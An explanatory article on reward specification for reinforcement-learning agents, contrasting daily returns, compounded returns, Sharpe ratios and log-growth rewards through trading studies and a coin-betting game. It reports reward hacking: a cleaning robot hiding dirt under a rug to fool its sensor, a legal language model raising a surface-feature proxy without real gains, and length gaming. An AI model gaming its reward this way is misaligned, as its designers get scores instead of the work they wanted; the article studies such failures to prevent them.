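# Reward specification for sequential decision agents: how daily returns, episodic returns and risk-adjusted ratios diverge from the intended goal

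## Rewards, returns and intended goals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to take actions that earn a high numerical reward. Engineers have used it to train programs that play video games, trade shares, control traffic lights and answer questions. Reward specification means choosing the reward for each task so that an agent that earns a lot of it also does what its designers want.

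The intended objective is what the designers want, whether or not anyone has written it down. The proxy reward is the number that the agent learns to maximise. The two often differ because the objective is hard to measure, so designers use whatever number a sensor, scoreboard or account statement provides. Finance offers unusually clear cases because its proxies are exact formulas, so anyone can calculate how far they differ from the goal.

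### The agent, its policy and its reward

A cleaning robot illustrates the basic terms. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, simulated one on a floor of 25 squares, four of them dirty and one holding a disposal bin. The state is everything the robot observes: what lies on each square, where the robot stands, and whether it is carrying dirt. At each step it takes one of six actions. It can move in four directions, vacuum (which also empties its load when it stands on the bin), or throw a rug over the dirt beneath it. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from the state. An episode is one complete run, here 40 steps, after which the floor resets.

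The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) defines it by six components: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the probability of each starting state, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A reward with this property is Markovian. For example, a reward equal to the number of clean squares is Markovian, but a prize for the cleanest week of the year is Markovian only if the state includes a record of the earlier weeks.

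The agent tries to maximise the expected value of its cumulative reward, which adds up the rewards r of successive steps with shrinking weights:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Textbooks call G the "return", but "cumulative reward" avoids confusion with investment returns. The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calculates that with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17, which gives the agent a mild reason to hurry. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters. Osei used γ = 0.95, which reduces a reward 20 steps away to a little over a third of its face value. The reward hypothesis holds that every goal can be expressed as a cumulative reward of this kind, but this is disputed.

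Osei's robot earned its reward from a cheap sensor that counts the squares that do not look dirty. A rug hides dirt from the sensor. Vacuuming also raises the count immediately, so the sensor gives no added reward for taking the dirt to the bin, which is the intended goal. After 500 training episodes on this signal, plus small hints about distance, the robot's final policy scored 23 out of a possible 24, but it used the rug twice and put no dirt in the bin. Osei also wrote two policies by hand and ran them on 20 random floor plans. The policy that hid dirt averaged 24.0 on the sensor, while the one that took dirt to the bin averaged 23.9 and delivered an average of 3.6 of the four loads.

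To fix this, Osei penalized each use of the rug and any dirt still on board at the end, and added recordings of proper cleaning to the training data. The new policy did not use the rug and delivered two of four loads. Designing the penalty required knowing both tricks in advance, and the training used a single floor plan. Osei also built the loophole on purpose, so the experiment illustrates the mechanism but does not show how often designers leave a loophole by accident.

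### Three scores for the same four days

Now let the agent be a trader. Its state might hold recent prices and its own holdings, its actions are purchases and sales, and an episode is a stretch of trading days. Write W₀ for the portfolio's starting value and Wₜ for its value at the end of day t. The daily return is the percentage change over one day:

rₜ = (Wₜ − Wₜ₋₁) / Wₜ₋₁

The episodic return is the total result of the run. For a portfolio over T days, that is the change from start to finish:

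R = W_T / W₀ − 1 = (1 + r₁)(1 + r₂) … (1 + r_T) − 1

The Sharpe ratio, which the economist William Sharpe devised, sets gain against risk. It is the mean return above the risk-free rate (what cash would have earned), divided by the standard deviation of the return, a measure of how widely the daily figures scatter around their mean:

S = (mean of rₜ − risk-free rate) / (standard deviation of rₜ)

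Investors widely use the Sharpe ratio to rate funds and their managers. In *Revisiting Hypothesis Testing with the Sharpe Ratio*, O'Connor suggests that the ratio owes much of its popularity to combining two statistics that investors already care about.

Take three portfolios over four days, with a risk-free rate of zero.

| Portfolio | Daily returns (%) | Sum of daily returns | Change in wealth | Sharpe ratio |
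|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2, 0, +2, 0 | 4% | +4.0% | 1.0 |
| B | +10, −6, +10, −6 | 8% | +6.9% | 0.25 |
| C | +50, −40, +50, −40 | 20% | −19.0% | 0.11 |

Each score has a different winner. C has by far the largest sum of daily returns but loses 19 percent of its owner's money, because a gain of 50 percent followed by a loss of 40 percent multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, and two such rounds leave 0.81. B ends with the most money. A has the best Sharpe ratio, because its returns average 1 percent a day and stay within one point of that average, while B's average 2 percent and differ from it by eight points. The standard deviations in the table are calculated by dividing by the number of days. The usual sample formula, given in *PM Risk to Reward*, divides by one day fewer, which lowers the three ratios to 0.87, 0.22 and 0.10 but does not change their order.

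Each of these scores suits a different goal. A gambler who stakes a fresh $100 every morning, whatever happened the day before, makes $20 on C. A saver who puts in a lump sum and waits wants B. An investor who can borrow without interest could double the position in A, earn +4, 0, +4 and 0 percent, and finish 8.2 percent up, ahead of B and with a quarter of its scatter. Doubling the position leaves the Sharpe ratio at 1.0, so the ratio can't be used to decide how much to invest.

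Problems arise when the designers have one of these aims but the agent's reward is based on another. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a reward as misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the order of preference given by the true objective. The reward's numerical values don't have to match the objective's as long as the ranking does. Here the sum of daily returns ranks C above B above A, while the Sharpe ratio reverses that order.

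### Where the gap opens

A reward and a goal can part company in three places, and each calls for a different remedy.

Sometimes the reward measures the wrong quantity, as with the dirt sensor, or a chess program that earns points for capturing pieces and loses the game while collecting them. Rewards like the chess program's mix a means with an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) constructs a simple case in which even a slight mixture leads an agent that maximises the reward to perform badly on the true reward. Pan and colleagues sorted errors in proxy rewards into three types, which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists as misweighting, ontological and scope errors. Roughly, a designer may give the right considerations the wrong weights, use a different quantity to stand for the same idea,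 or measure over too small an area or too short a time.

In portfolio C, by contrast, the daily returns are exact, but adding them is a mistake because returns compound. More accurate measurement would not fix this error, or the errors that can arise from averaging even the right quantity over chance outcomes. A policy that earns 4 for certain has the same expected reward as one that earns 0 or 8 on a coin toss, but few people would be indifferent between them if the reward were their pension. In some repeated bets, average wealth can even rise while most of the people who take the gamble end up poorer.

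An agent may also estimate or learn the right objective badly. Nobody can observe the true mean and standard deviation of an investment's returns, so the Sharpe ratio has to be estimated from past returns, and four days of data are far too few. Murphy points out that even a correct reward is hard to optimise when it is zero for almost every state and action, because the agent rarely gets feedback.

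When an agent explores too little, its behavior can look like the result of a wrong reward. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a teaching tool in which an agent crosses a five-by-five grid to a goal worth +10 and should avoid two pits worth −10 each. When students change the value of a pit to +5, the agent starts entering pits. An agent that learned well would still go to the goal, because with the tool's discount factor of 0.95 and small penalty for each step, the eight-step walk to the goal is worth about 6.4 at the start, and the four-step walk into the nearest pit about 4.0. The students' agent found the pit first and explored too little to discover something better. With the pit at +20, the walk into it is worth nearly 17, and entering it becomes the best policy.

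Jueng advises comparing the agent's behaviour with that of a perfect optimiser of the same reward. If the perfect optimiser would also dive into the pit, the reward is at fault. A computer can work out the perfect policy exactly for a grid of 25 squares, but nobody can do this for a stock market, so people often argue about whether a disappointing agent had a bad reward or too little training.

### Goodhart's law

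The general warning about proxies is older than reinforcement learning. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a pattern which holds steadily in past data is apt to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control. Most people know the looser version, in which a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms that share the name:

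- Regressional: the measure is the goal plus some noise, so choosing the highest scores also selects for noise. In the example of *Embedded Agency* (2019), a basketball team drafts its players on height alone.
- Extremal: very high or low scores lie in a region where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limit, just where the damage is worst.
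- Causal: pushing the measure up does not push the goal up with it. Informative answers tend to be long, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how a language model under a reward that favours length could write longer answers that are no better.
- Adversarial: someone with different aims exploits the measure. In a story from colonial India, possibly a legend, the British paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

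The robot's rug is an example of the causal variant because it changes the reading without removing the dirt. Portfolio C is an example of the extremal variant. Over two days, wealth grows by r₁ + r₂ + r₁r₂, so the sum of daily returns omits only the last term. That term lowers growth by 0.6 of a percentage point for B and by 20 points for C. A designer who had seen only calm markets would find the sum an excellent proxy for final wealth, but an agent that maximises the sum has a strong incentive to move into volatile markets, where the proxy is less accurate.

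Opinions differ on how much the regressional variant of Goodhart's law matters. *Embedded Agency* treats it as the easiest variant to beat, because a statistician who knows how noisy the measure is can correct for it. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* doubts that it belongs under the law, since any imperfect measure is expected to have some error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives a reason to take it more seriously. The effect is very weak when the noise follows a normal distribution, but when the noise follows a power law and huge errors are more common than huge values of the goal, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. Choosing the option with the highest score is then worse than choosing one with a fairly high score.

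Karwowski and colleagues tested how often Goodhart's law applies in reinforcement learning. They generated small artificial MDPs (grids, cliffs, trees and random networks), drew random pairs of true and proxy rewards, and optimised the proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true reward peaked and then fell. This figure is a poor guide to the rate in real projects, because it counts any fall, however small, and a careful designer would not pick a proxy at random. It does show that over-optimisation can occur in simple environments.

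Karwowski and colleagues use geometry to explain why optimising a proxy can first help and then harm the intended goal. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. All possible policies together form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction in that space. If the proxy and the goal point less than 90 degrees apart, moving the policy to increase one nearly always increases the other at first. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn along it, and the new direction may raise the proxy reward while lowering the goal reward. Karwowski and colleagues therefore propose stopping before the turn that could do harm, which requires a bound on the angle between the two rewards. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) concludes that a very capable agent maximising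 a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the designers specify the proxy in astronomical detail, while an agent of limited ability can still do some good with the same proxy.

A proxy reward can rise without even an initial gain in the true reward. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a language model for legal reasoning whose proxy reward scored surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero throughout. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward averaged 0.03.

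## A stock trader rewarded with daily returns and judged by its Sharpe ratio

In *An Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Algorithmic Trading*, Théate and Ernst (2020) described the Trading Deep Q-Network (TDQN), a program named after the Deep Q-Network (DQN) algorithm that trades a single stock once a day. They wanted it to achieve the highest possible average Sharpe ratio across stock markets, but they trained it on its daily return.

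### Two actions and a daily reward

Each day the agent receives the stock's recent prices and trading volumes, along with its own current position. It can go fully long, putting all its cash into the stock, or fully short, borrowing shares and selling them so that it gains when the price falls. It can't hold cash or take a partial position. A neural network estimates the cumulative reward that would follow from each action, and the agent takes the one with the higher estimate.

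Every trade costs 0.1 percent of the money traded, which stands in for commissions and the slightly worse prices that real traders get. To switch from long to short, the agent sells its shares, then borrows and sells the same number again, so a switch costs about 0.2 percent of the portfolio. The reward is the daily return after these costs.

The daily return gives the agent feedback after every decision, about 1,500 times in one pass through six years of data. A reward equal to the final Sharpe ratio would arrive only once per pass, and the agent would have to work out which of its 1,500 decisions had helped. The daily return also doesn't depend on the size of the portfolio. When the stock rises 1 percent, a fully invested agent gets the same reward whether it owns 100 shares or 200, whereas a reward in dollars would be twice as large for 200 shares.

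Théate and Ernst acknowledged that their reward did not match their goal. They described the sum of daily returns as very close to profit, and as a "relaxation" of the Sharpe ratio. In optimisation, a relaxation replaces a hard problem with an easier one, usually by dropping a constraint. Here they dropped the ratio's denominator, which measures risk.

For this particular agent, the substitution costs less than one might expect. On a day when the stock returns x, a long position earns x and a new short position earns −x. The agent's choices change the sign of each day's return but hardly change its size, so the average squared return, q, is nearly the same for every policy. The variance equals q minus the square of the mean return m. With a risk-free rate of zero, the Sharpe ratio is therefore

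S = m / √(q − m²)

which rises whenever m rises. Before costs and discounting, the policy with the largest sum of daily returns also has close to the largest Sharpe ratio. The Tesla results fit this reasoning: the agent and four simple strategies all had volatilities between 46 and 58 percent a year.

The argument fails for an agent that can choose how much to invest, since doubling the stake raises the reward but not the Sharpe ratio. TDQN's small set of actions keeps the proxy close to the goal but also prevents the agent from reducing risk when markets are turbulent.

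### The test on 30 stocks

Théate and Ernst tested the method on 25 companies and five index funds from America, Europe and Asia, which they counted as 30 stocks. They trained a separate agent for each, with the same settings throughout, on data from 2012 to 2017 and tested it on data from 2018 and 2019. Each stock has only one price history, so they replayed it with different sequences of trades, assuming the agent's trades were too small to move the price.

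The TDQN agents' average annual Sharpe ratio was 0.404, against 0.369 for buying the stock on the first day and holding it. Of two standard active strategies, the one that follows price trends averaged −0.331 and the one that bets against them averaged −0.056. TDQN beat buy-and-hold on 15 stocks, lost to it on 12 and tied on three. Without two of the companies, the Chinese search firm Baidu and the Japanese brewer Kirin, buy-and-hold has a slightly higher average than TDQN.

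Théate and Ernst examined two stocks in detail, with a starting balance of $100,000. The drawdown in the table is the largest fall from a peak to a later low.

| Stock and strategy | Sharpe ratio | Profit | Largest drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, one TDQN run | 1.484 | $100,288 | 17% |
| Apple, buy-and-hold | 1.239 | $79,823 | 39% |
| Tesla, one TDQN run | 0.261 | $98 | 59% |
| Tesla, buy-and-hold | 0.508 | $29,847 | 53% |

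The agent followed the major trends in Apple's stock, usually with a short lag, and doubled its money. When it traded Tesla, whose price swings far more, it changed position more often despite the trading costs and after two years had almost exactly as much money as it started with.

The reward did mislead in the Tesla run. Multiplying the run's Sharpe ratio by its annual volatility of 52 percent gives an average daily return equivalent to 13.6 percent a year, so the daily returns add up to about 27 percent over the test. By that sum, the measure used in training, the run was clearly successful. But the account gained only 0.1 percent, because returns compound and the sum ignores that.

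On three American index funds, which track the Dow Jones, the S&P 500 and the NASDAQ 100, the agent learned only to buy and hold, so its Sharpe ratio equalled that of buy-and-hold to three decimal places. Théate and Ernst explain that the agent becomes passive when active trading looks too uncertain. Changing position is worthwhile only if the expected gain exceeds the trading cost, and a broad index that mostly rises has few falls that an agent can predict well enough from past prices. In a separate experiment on Apple stock, they raised the trading cost in steps, and the agent traded less each time until it stopped altogether.

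### How the discount factor sets the trading frequency

The Sharpe ratio contains no discount factor, but the agent's cumulative reward does, and its value affects how often the agent trades. The cost of a switch falls on the day of the trade, while the gains arrive over the following days with shrinking weights. Suppose a switch costs 0.2 percent and then brings an extra gain of g every day. The agent should switch if

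g + γg + γ²g + … = g / (1 − γ) > 0.2%

The new position has to gain 0.2 percent in a single day when γ = 0, but only 0.02 percent a day when γ = 0.9. A low discount factor therefore has the same effect as a higher trading cost, and Théate and Ernst report that a small γ makes the agent trade less.

They also recommend a high discount factor as a guard against trading too often. This can be consistent with the earlier claim because the effect of the discount factor depends on how long an opportunity lasts. Suppose going short for one day would gain 0.3 percent more than staying long, after which the agent would need to switch back. With γ = 0, the agent counts the 0.3 percent gain and the 0.2 percent cost of going short, so it trades. With γ close to 1, it also counts the 0.2 percent cost of switching back, so it stays long.

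Théate and Ernst found that the best value of the discount factor γ was neither very small nor very large. Tuning γ changes the agent's objective, even if the stated goal stays the same. The effect of γ also depends on the length of a step. With γ = 0.99, the weights on all future rewards add up to 100, which gives an effective horizon of 100 steps. That is 100 days for an agent that trades daily but 25 hours for one that trades every 15 minutes.

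### Reward, market or luck

Théate and Ernst didn't train a second set of agents on a different reward, so we can't tell from their results how much of the narrow margin over buy-and-hold was due to the reward. Several other causes also contributed to that margin.

Results also varied between training runs. Over 50 runs on Tesla, the average Sharpe ratio was 0.621, well above the 0.261 of the run in the table and better than buy-and-hold. On Apple, the average was 1.424, close to the single run. The Tesla agents started from the same settings and differed only by chance, yet the gap between the run in the table and the average was ten times the gap between TDQN and buy-and-hold across all 30 stocks.

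The test period was also short. A Sharpe ratio estimated from two years of returns has a standard error of about 0.7 (one divided by the square root of the number of years), so one stock's result is weak evidence of a policy's quality. Averaging over 30 stocks helps, but less than 30 independent tests would, because stocks tend to rise and fall together.

An agent also learns from one period and trades in another, while the distribution of daily returns keeps shifting. The Tesla agents did much better on their training data than on the test data, a sign that they had partly memorised the past. The Apple agents did better on the test data for part of their training because 2018 and 2019 were easier years for trading Apple. Théate and Ernst chose a period without the 2008 financial crisis, since such an abrupt change would have made training unstable. Their agents also observed only prices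 and volumes, without news or company reports to explain price moves.

Later work suggests that the choice of test period can matter more than the choice of reward. *GIFT* (2026), which uses a language model to help design a trading agent's observations and reward, tests fixed designs in six successive periods. One design's Sharpe ratio ranged from −1.27 to 2.86 across the periods. In four of them, its ratio was within about 0.5 of that of an alternative reward design, and part of that difference may come from a change in what the agent observed.

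An agent chosen for its past Sharpe ratio can still do worse than one that was rejected. *CLaC@FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* (2026), an entry to a trading competition, selected the agent with the best ratio on validation data, 3.29 for Tesla. On the later test data, that agent earned 53 percent with a drawdown of 36 percent, while a rejected agent earned 55 percent with a drawdown of 19 percent.

The reward probably explains little of TDQN's modest average Sharpe ratio, because the agent's two actions tie that ratio closely to the sum of daily returns. The reward matters more for final wealth, as the Tesla run shows. Testing this properly requires comparing agents that differ only in their reward.

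### Comparisons that change only the reward

Many proposals for better trading rewards don't compare agents that differ only in their reward. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading* (Srivastava, Aryan and Singh, 2025) combines return, downside risk and two market-adjusted measures into one reward. An agent trained on it reached a peak profit of 42 percent on NVIDIA stock, against 38 percent for competing strategies. Those strategies differed from the agent in much more than the reward, so the result can't show that the new reward helped.

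Four studies from 2025 and 2026 give a better view, because each kept the learning method fixed while it changed the reward:

- Bertašius (2025), in *The use of Reinforcement Learning in Algorithmic Trading*, a bachelor's thesis, trained the same DQN to trade euros against dollars every 15 minutes, with five random seeds per reward.
- Liu and Yang (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment*, adjusted a portfolio of 200 large American companies every month from 2000 to 2020. They retrained their agents each year and used two learning algorithms, PPO and DDPG.
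- Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *AllocFlow*, traded 20 cryptocurrency futures every hour. Their system first imitated an existing strategy and then improved through reinforcement learning.
- Saidd (2026), in *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading*, started with a profit reward for hourly euro-dollar trading and added penalties and bonuses in stages, up to 11 components.

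The table gives each agent's Sharpe ratio. A profit reward here means a change in account value or a return, and a composite reward mixes profit with penalties. The ratios are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Profit reward | Risk-adjusted reward | Composite reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertašius | 1.14 | 0.30 (downside risk) | 0.96 |
| Liu and Yang, PPO | 0.94 | 0.41 (Sharpe), 0.85 (downside risk) | none |
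| Liu and Yang, DDPG | 0.42 | 0.03 (Sharpe), 0.62 (downside risk) | none |
| Wang and colleagues | 2.15 | 2.19 (Sharpe) | none |
| Saidd, training data only | 0.41 | none | 0.77 |

A reward that resembles the goal more closely can be harder to learn from. In the first three rows, agents rewarded based on the Sharpe ratio, or a close variant of it, often had a lower Sharpe ratio than agents rewarded only for profit.

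Bertašius calculates each risk-adjusted reward from the last 100 returns, only one of which comes from the current day's trade. The agent doesn't observe most of the others, so the reward isn't Markovian for it. Liu and Yang used the differential Sharpe ratio, which estimates how much each new return changes a running Sharpe ratio. This reward performed worst with both of their algorithms.

Wang and colleagues avoided this problem. For each moment in the training data, their system generates eight candidate portfolios, scales them to the same total exposure, holds each one fixed for the next 24 hours and calculates its Sharpe ratio over that period, so each score belongs to a single decision. Training on the Sharpe reward produced about the same Sharpe ratio as training on total return, and the difference of 0.04 is smaller than the typical variation between random seeds (0.09). The Sharpe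 reward reduced the largest drawdown from 17 to 13 percent, but it also lowered the annual return from 61 to 51 percent. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) reports that a Sharpe-based objective had the highest average test Sharpe ratio of three methods over ten yearly tests.

Making the reward more realistic doesn't always help. When Wang and colleagues subtracted trading fees from the reward, their system traded a third less, but its Sharpe ratio fell from 2.19 to 1.37 and its drawdown doubled to 26 percent. These results come from a single run. The reward was also still based on holding a fixed portfolio for one day, while the deployed system revised its positions every hour. With another reward, which they describe as risk-adjusted return, the system lost money and had a Sharpe ratio of −0.48.

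Composite rewards have a mixed record. Bertašius's version subtracted penalties for volatility, trading costs and drawdown. It cut the largest drawdown from about 8 to 4 percent of the starting account, but also reduced profit from 9.3 to 6.6 percent. Saidd's first addition to the profit reward lowered the Sharpe ratio from 0.41 to 0.24. Later additions raised it to 0.69, lowered it to 0.41 and finally raised it to 0.77. The components evidently interact, so a designer can't judge each one separately and add up the benefits.

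All four comparisons have weaknesses. Bertašius appears to have picked the best of 50 saved versions of each agent by its result on the test data, which inflates the results for every reward, especially those whose results vary widely. Bertašius also describes a simulator with trading costs but later writes that the study left them out. Liu and Yang averaged the portfolios of five networks into one, so they report no variation between seeds. They conclude that the profit reward always produced the best agent, but their DDPG results were better with the downside-risk reward. Saidd used one seed and evaluated the agents on their training data, even though a later year of prices was available.

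In another study, the choice of reward made little difference. *MLP-Initialized Reinforcement Learning for Exit Timing in SPX Short-Straddle Portfolios* (2026) studies an agent that decides when to close an options position that profits if the S&P 500 stays calm. Four versions of its reward, each tested with the same five random seeds, gave average Sharpe ratios between 1.63 and 1.68. The agent started from a network already trained on examples and controlled only the timing of the exit, so the reward had less influence on what it learned.

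The choice of available actions can affect an agent's Sharpe ratio more than the reward does. Saidd gave two agents the same 11-part reward but let one choose among ten actions and the other among three. The agent with ten actions earned 57 percent with a Sharpe ratio of 0.77, while the agent with three earned 33 percent with a ratio of 2.43. No change of reward in the same study changed the ratio nearly as much.

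Changing the reward can also change how an agent behaves without any one reward being clearly best. Ratshikombo and Ghaziasgar (2026) trained agents on Britain's FTSE index and tested them on other countries' indices, changing only the reward. Profit rewards led to aggressive trading and more variable results, while risk-aware rewards and sparse rewards, which arrive only occasionally, led to steadier policies with smaller drawdowns. Their conference abstract gives no figures. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar trade-off for agents that continuously offer to buy and sell the same asset. A full penalty on the holdings they accumulated worked well but lowered their returns.

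## A repeated bet whose average gain hides a likely loss

Portfolio C, which alternated between gains of 50 percent and losses of 40 percent, lost money although its daily returns added up to a large gain. Suppose a fair coin decides between the two outcomes, and the agent chooses what fraction of its wealth to stake each round. If its reward is its simple return, the agent will learn to bet far too much. Théate and Ernst's trading agent could not choose its stake, which kept its reward close to its goal.

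### A hundred tosses at full stakes

A player who stakes everything multiplies their wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so mean wealth grows by 5 percent a round. But a head and a tail, in either order, multiply wealth by 0.9, as each pair of days did for portfolio C. About half the tosses in a long game are heads, so the typical growth factor per round is √0.9 ≈ 0.949, which is a loss of about 5 percent.

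After 100 rounds, the mean wealth is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131 times the starting amount. The median player tosses 50 heads and ends with 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005 times the starting amount. A player needs at least 56 heads to finish ahead, and about 14 percent of players get them. Half of the mean comes from the roughly six players in a million who toss 72 or more heads and multiply their money at least 2.9 million times.

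*The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (Peters, 2019) uses this bet to explain ergodicity, an idea from physics. A quantity is ergodic if its average over time for one player equals its average across all possible outcomes. Wealth in this game is not ergodic, because the average across outcomes grows while almost every player's wealth shrinks towards zero. The logarithm of the growth factor is ergodic, since nearly every player's average over time approaches the expected value of −0.053 a round.

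### Simple and logarithmic returns

Let f be the fraction of wealth that the agent stakes. Its simple return is +0.5f on heads and −0.4f on tails, so its expected reward is 0.05f, which is highest at f = 1. The discount factor makes no difference, because today's stake doesn't change the percentage returns available tomorrow.

Rewarding the agent only at the end doesn't help either. If the reward is final wealth, its expected value after T rounds is W₀(1 + 0.05f)ᵀ, which is also highest at f = 1. Final wealth fully reflects compounding, but a few enormous fortunes dominate its average.

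Now pay the agent the logarithm of its growth factor, ln(1 + r), also known as the log return. The expected reward is

g(f) = ½ ln(1 + 0.5f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4f) = ½ ln(1 + 0.1f − 0.2f²)

The expression in the last bracket is largest where its slope, 0.1 − 0.4f, is zero. This happens at f = 0.25, so the agent stakes a quarter of its wealth. Its typical growth factor is then √1.0125, a gain of about 0.6 percent a round. At f = 0.5 typical growth is zero, and at any higher stake the typical player loses money even though the bet's average gain is positive.

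Log returns add up correctly because a logarithm turns multiplication into addition:

ln(W_T / W₀) = ln(1 + r₁) + ln(1 + r₂) + … + ln(1 + r_T)

For one head and one tail at full stakes, the simple returns add up to +10 percent, but wealth is multiplied by 0.9. The log returns add up to 0.405 − 0.511 ≈ −0.105, the logarithm of 0.9. Using log returns as rewards therefore gives the agent feedback after every round, and the undiscounted rewards add up to exactly the logarithm of its total growth.

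For small returns, ln(1 + r) is close to r − r²/2, so the average log return is roughly the average simple return minus half the variance. The TDQN agent's Tesla run was disappointing because half the variance was 13.5 percent a year, which cancelled almost all of the average return.

### What learning agents do with the bet

A learning agent only estimates its expected reward from experience, so it might avoid the trap by accident. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, using PPO, a standard learning algorithm, on its default settings. They trained one agent on the money it gained or lost, and another on the change in the logarithm of its wealth. Each agent started with 100 units of money and chose its stake each round. After 100,000 training episodes, they ran each policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds.

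| Reward | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Money gained | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in log wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Change in a learned function of wealth | 17,517 | 956,884 |

Neither of the first two agents found the best policy for its own reward. For the log agent, that policy was a constant stake of 25 percent, which would give a median of about 50,000, but its median and mean both match a constant stake of about 10 percent. The money agent would have done best by its reward at full stakes, with a median of around 10⁻²¹, but its actual median matches a stake of about 70 percent. Baumann and colleagues note that the numbers differ between training runs and that agents with the log reward sometimes settled on never betting.

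The log agent also had the higher mean, even though the money agent was trained to maximise it. Over a million runs of its policy, the money agent's mean rose to about 48,000, because the larger sample included some of the rare fortunes. A designer who compares average wealth over 100 test runs will therefore often underestimate the mean of a risky policy. The money agent had learned to value high stakes from the same rare fortunes during training.

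The last row of the table comes from a method for tasks in which nobody knows how the rewards compound. Baumann and colleagues recorded one game at full stakes and estimated v(u), the average squared size of the next change when wealth is u. They then rescaled wealth with the function

h(x) = ∫ du / √v(u)

and paid the agent the change in h. The function compresses the scale where changes tend to be large. In the coin game, changes are proportional to wealth, so √v(u) is proportional to u and the integral is a logarithm. The method can thus find the right reward from data alone. By contrast, an exponential transformation that is common in risk-averse reinforcement learning always produced agents that staked nothing.

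There is less evidence from tasks other than betting. Baumann and colleagues used a similar method to train agents to balance a pole on a cart and to move a jointed arm to a target, then tested them with a longer pole and with one link of the arm lengthened. Over five runs, the method helped slightly with the pole, and only the agents trained with it could control the altered arm. In *Beyond expected value*, Sheng and Baumann (2025) added an estimate of long-run growth to the usual objective. Their agents had higher median scores than a standard agent at every weight tested for the growth term when landing a simulated spacecraft, and at most weights when balancing a pole. Rewards in these tasks don't compound as wealth does, so the gains may come from reducing the influence of extreme rewards.

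Another fix changes the training but not the reward. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that face the same bet many times within one training episode and learn to bet more cautiously. In long episodes, huge fortunes become so rare that the agent hardly ever encounters one, and its estimate of the average moves towards the typical result. The agent is cautious only because its experience is limited. If it had an accurate estimate of the average, it would still stake everything.

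Some researchers train agents to maximise the average reward per step over an endless run. Baumann and colleagues explain in their 2026 tutorial that this objective also leads to full stakes, because it still averages over chance outcomes before averaging over time. Including wealth in the state makes the money reward Markovian but doesn't change the best stake.

A long enough horizon solves the problem in the tutorial's opening example, but not in the coin game. In the tutorial, a delivery robot earns 90 points by a short route with a 1 percent risk that someone destroys it, or 80 points by a safe route. The short route has the higher average for a single trip, at 89 points. But a destroyed robot earns nothing more, so over 23 or more trips the safe route has the higher expected total, and an ordinary agent with a long enough horizon would choose it.

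### Is growth the right goal?

The case for growth goes back to *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956), in which Kelly imagined a gambler who receives baseball results over an unreliable private wire before the bookmakers hear them. Staking everything on each tip maximises the gambler's expected wealth, but sooner or later a wrong tip leaves the gambler broke. Kelly proved that a gambler who stakes the fraction that maximises expected log growth will eventually get ahead of one who uses any other fixed fraction, and stay ahead. This fraction, now called the Kelly stake, is a quarter in the coin game.

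Kelly chose the logarithm because it "is additive in repeated bets", so the law of large numbers applies to it. He didn't need to assume that the gambler dislikes risk. Peters builds on this idea in a broader theory he calls ergodicity economics. In his view, people should judge a gamble by how fast their wealth would grow over time, because no one experiences the average of all possible outcomes.

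Most economists start instead from expected utility. They give each level of wealth W a subjective value, its utility u(W), and recommend the choice with the highest average utility. The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed the logarithm as a utility function in 1738, but he also accepted the square root. Each function implies a different stake in the coin game:

| What the player maximises | Stake | Mean wealth after 100 rounds | Median wealth | Players ahead |
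|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected W | 100% | 131 | 0.005 | 14% |
| Expected √W | 50% | 11.8 | 1.0 | 46% |
| Expected ln W | 25% | 3.5 | 1.9 | 69% |
| Expected −1/W | 12.5% | 1.9 | 1.6 | 82% |

Wealth is in multiples of the starting amount. The economist Paul Samuelson argued that there is no general reason to prefer the logarithm to the utilities in the other rows. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (Samuelson, 2011), the reprint of a 1971 paper, he rejects the idea that everyone should approach the Kelly stake when the game is long. Square-root utility is a counterexample. The expected value of √W after T rounds is √W₀ multiplied by the same factor T times, and that factor is largest at f = 0.5. A player with this utility should therefore stake half of their current wealth each round, whether the game lasts one round or a thousand.

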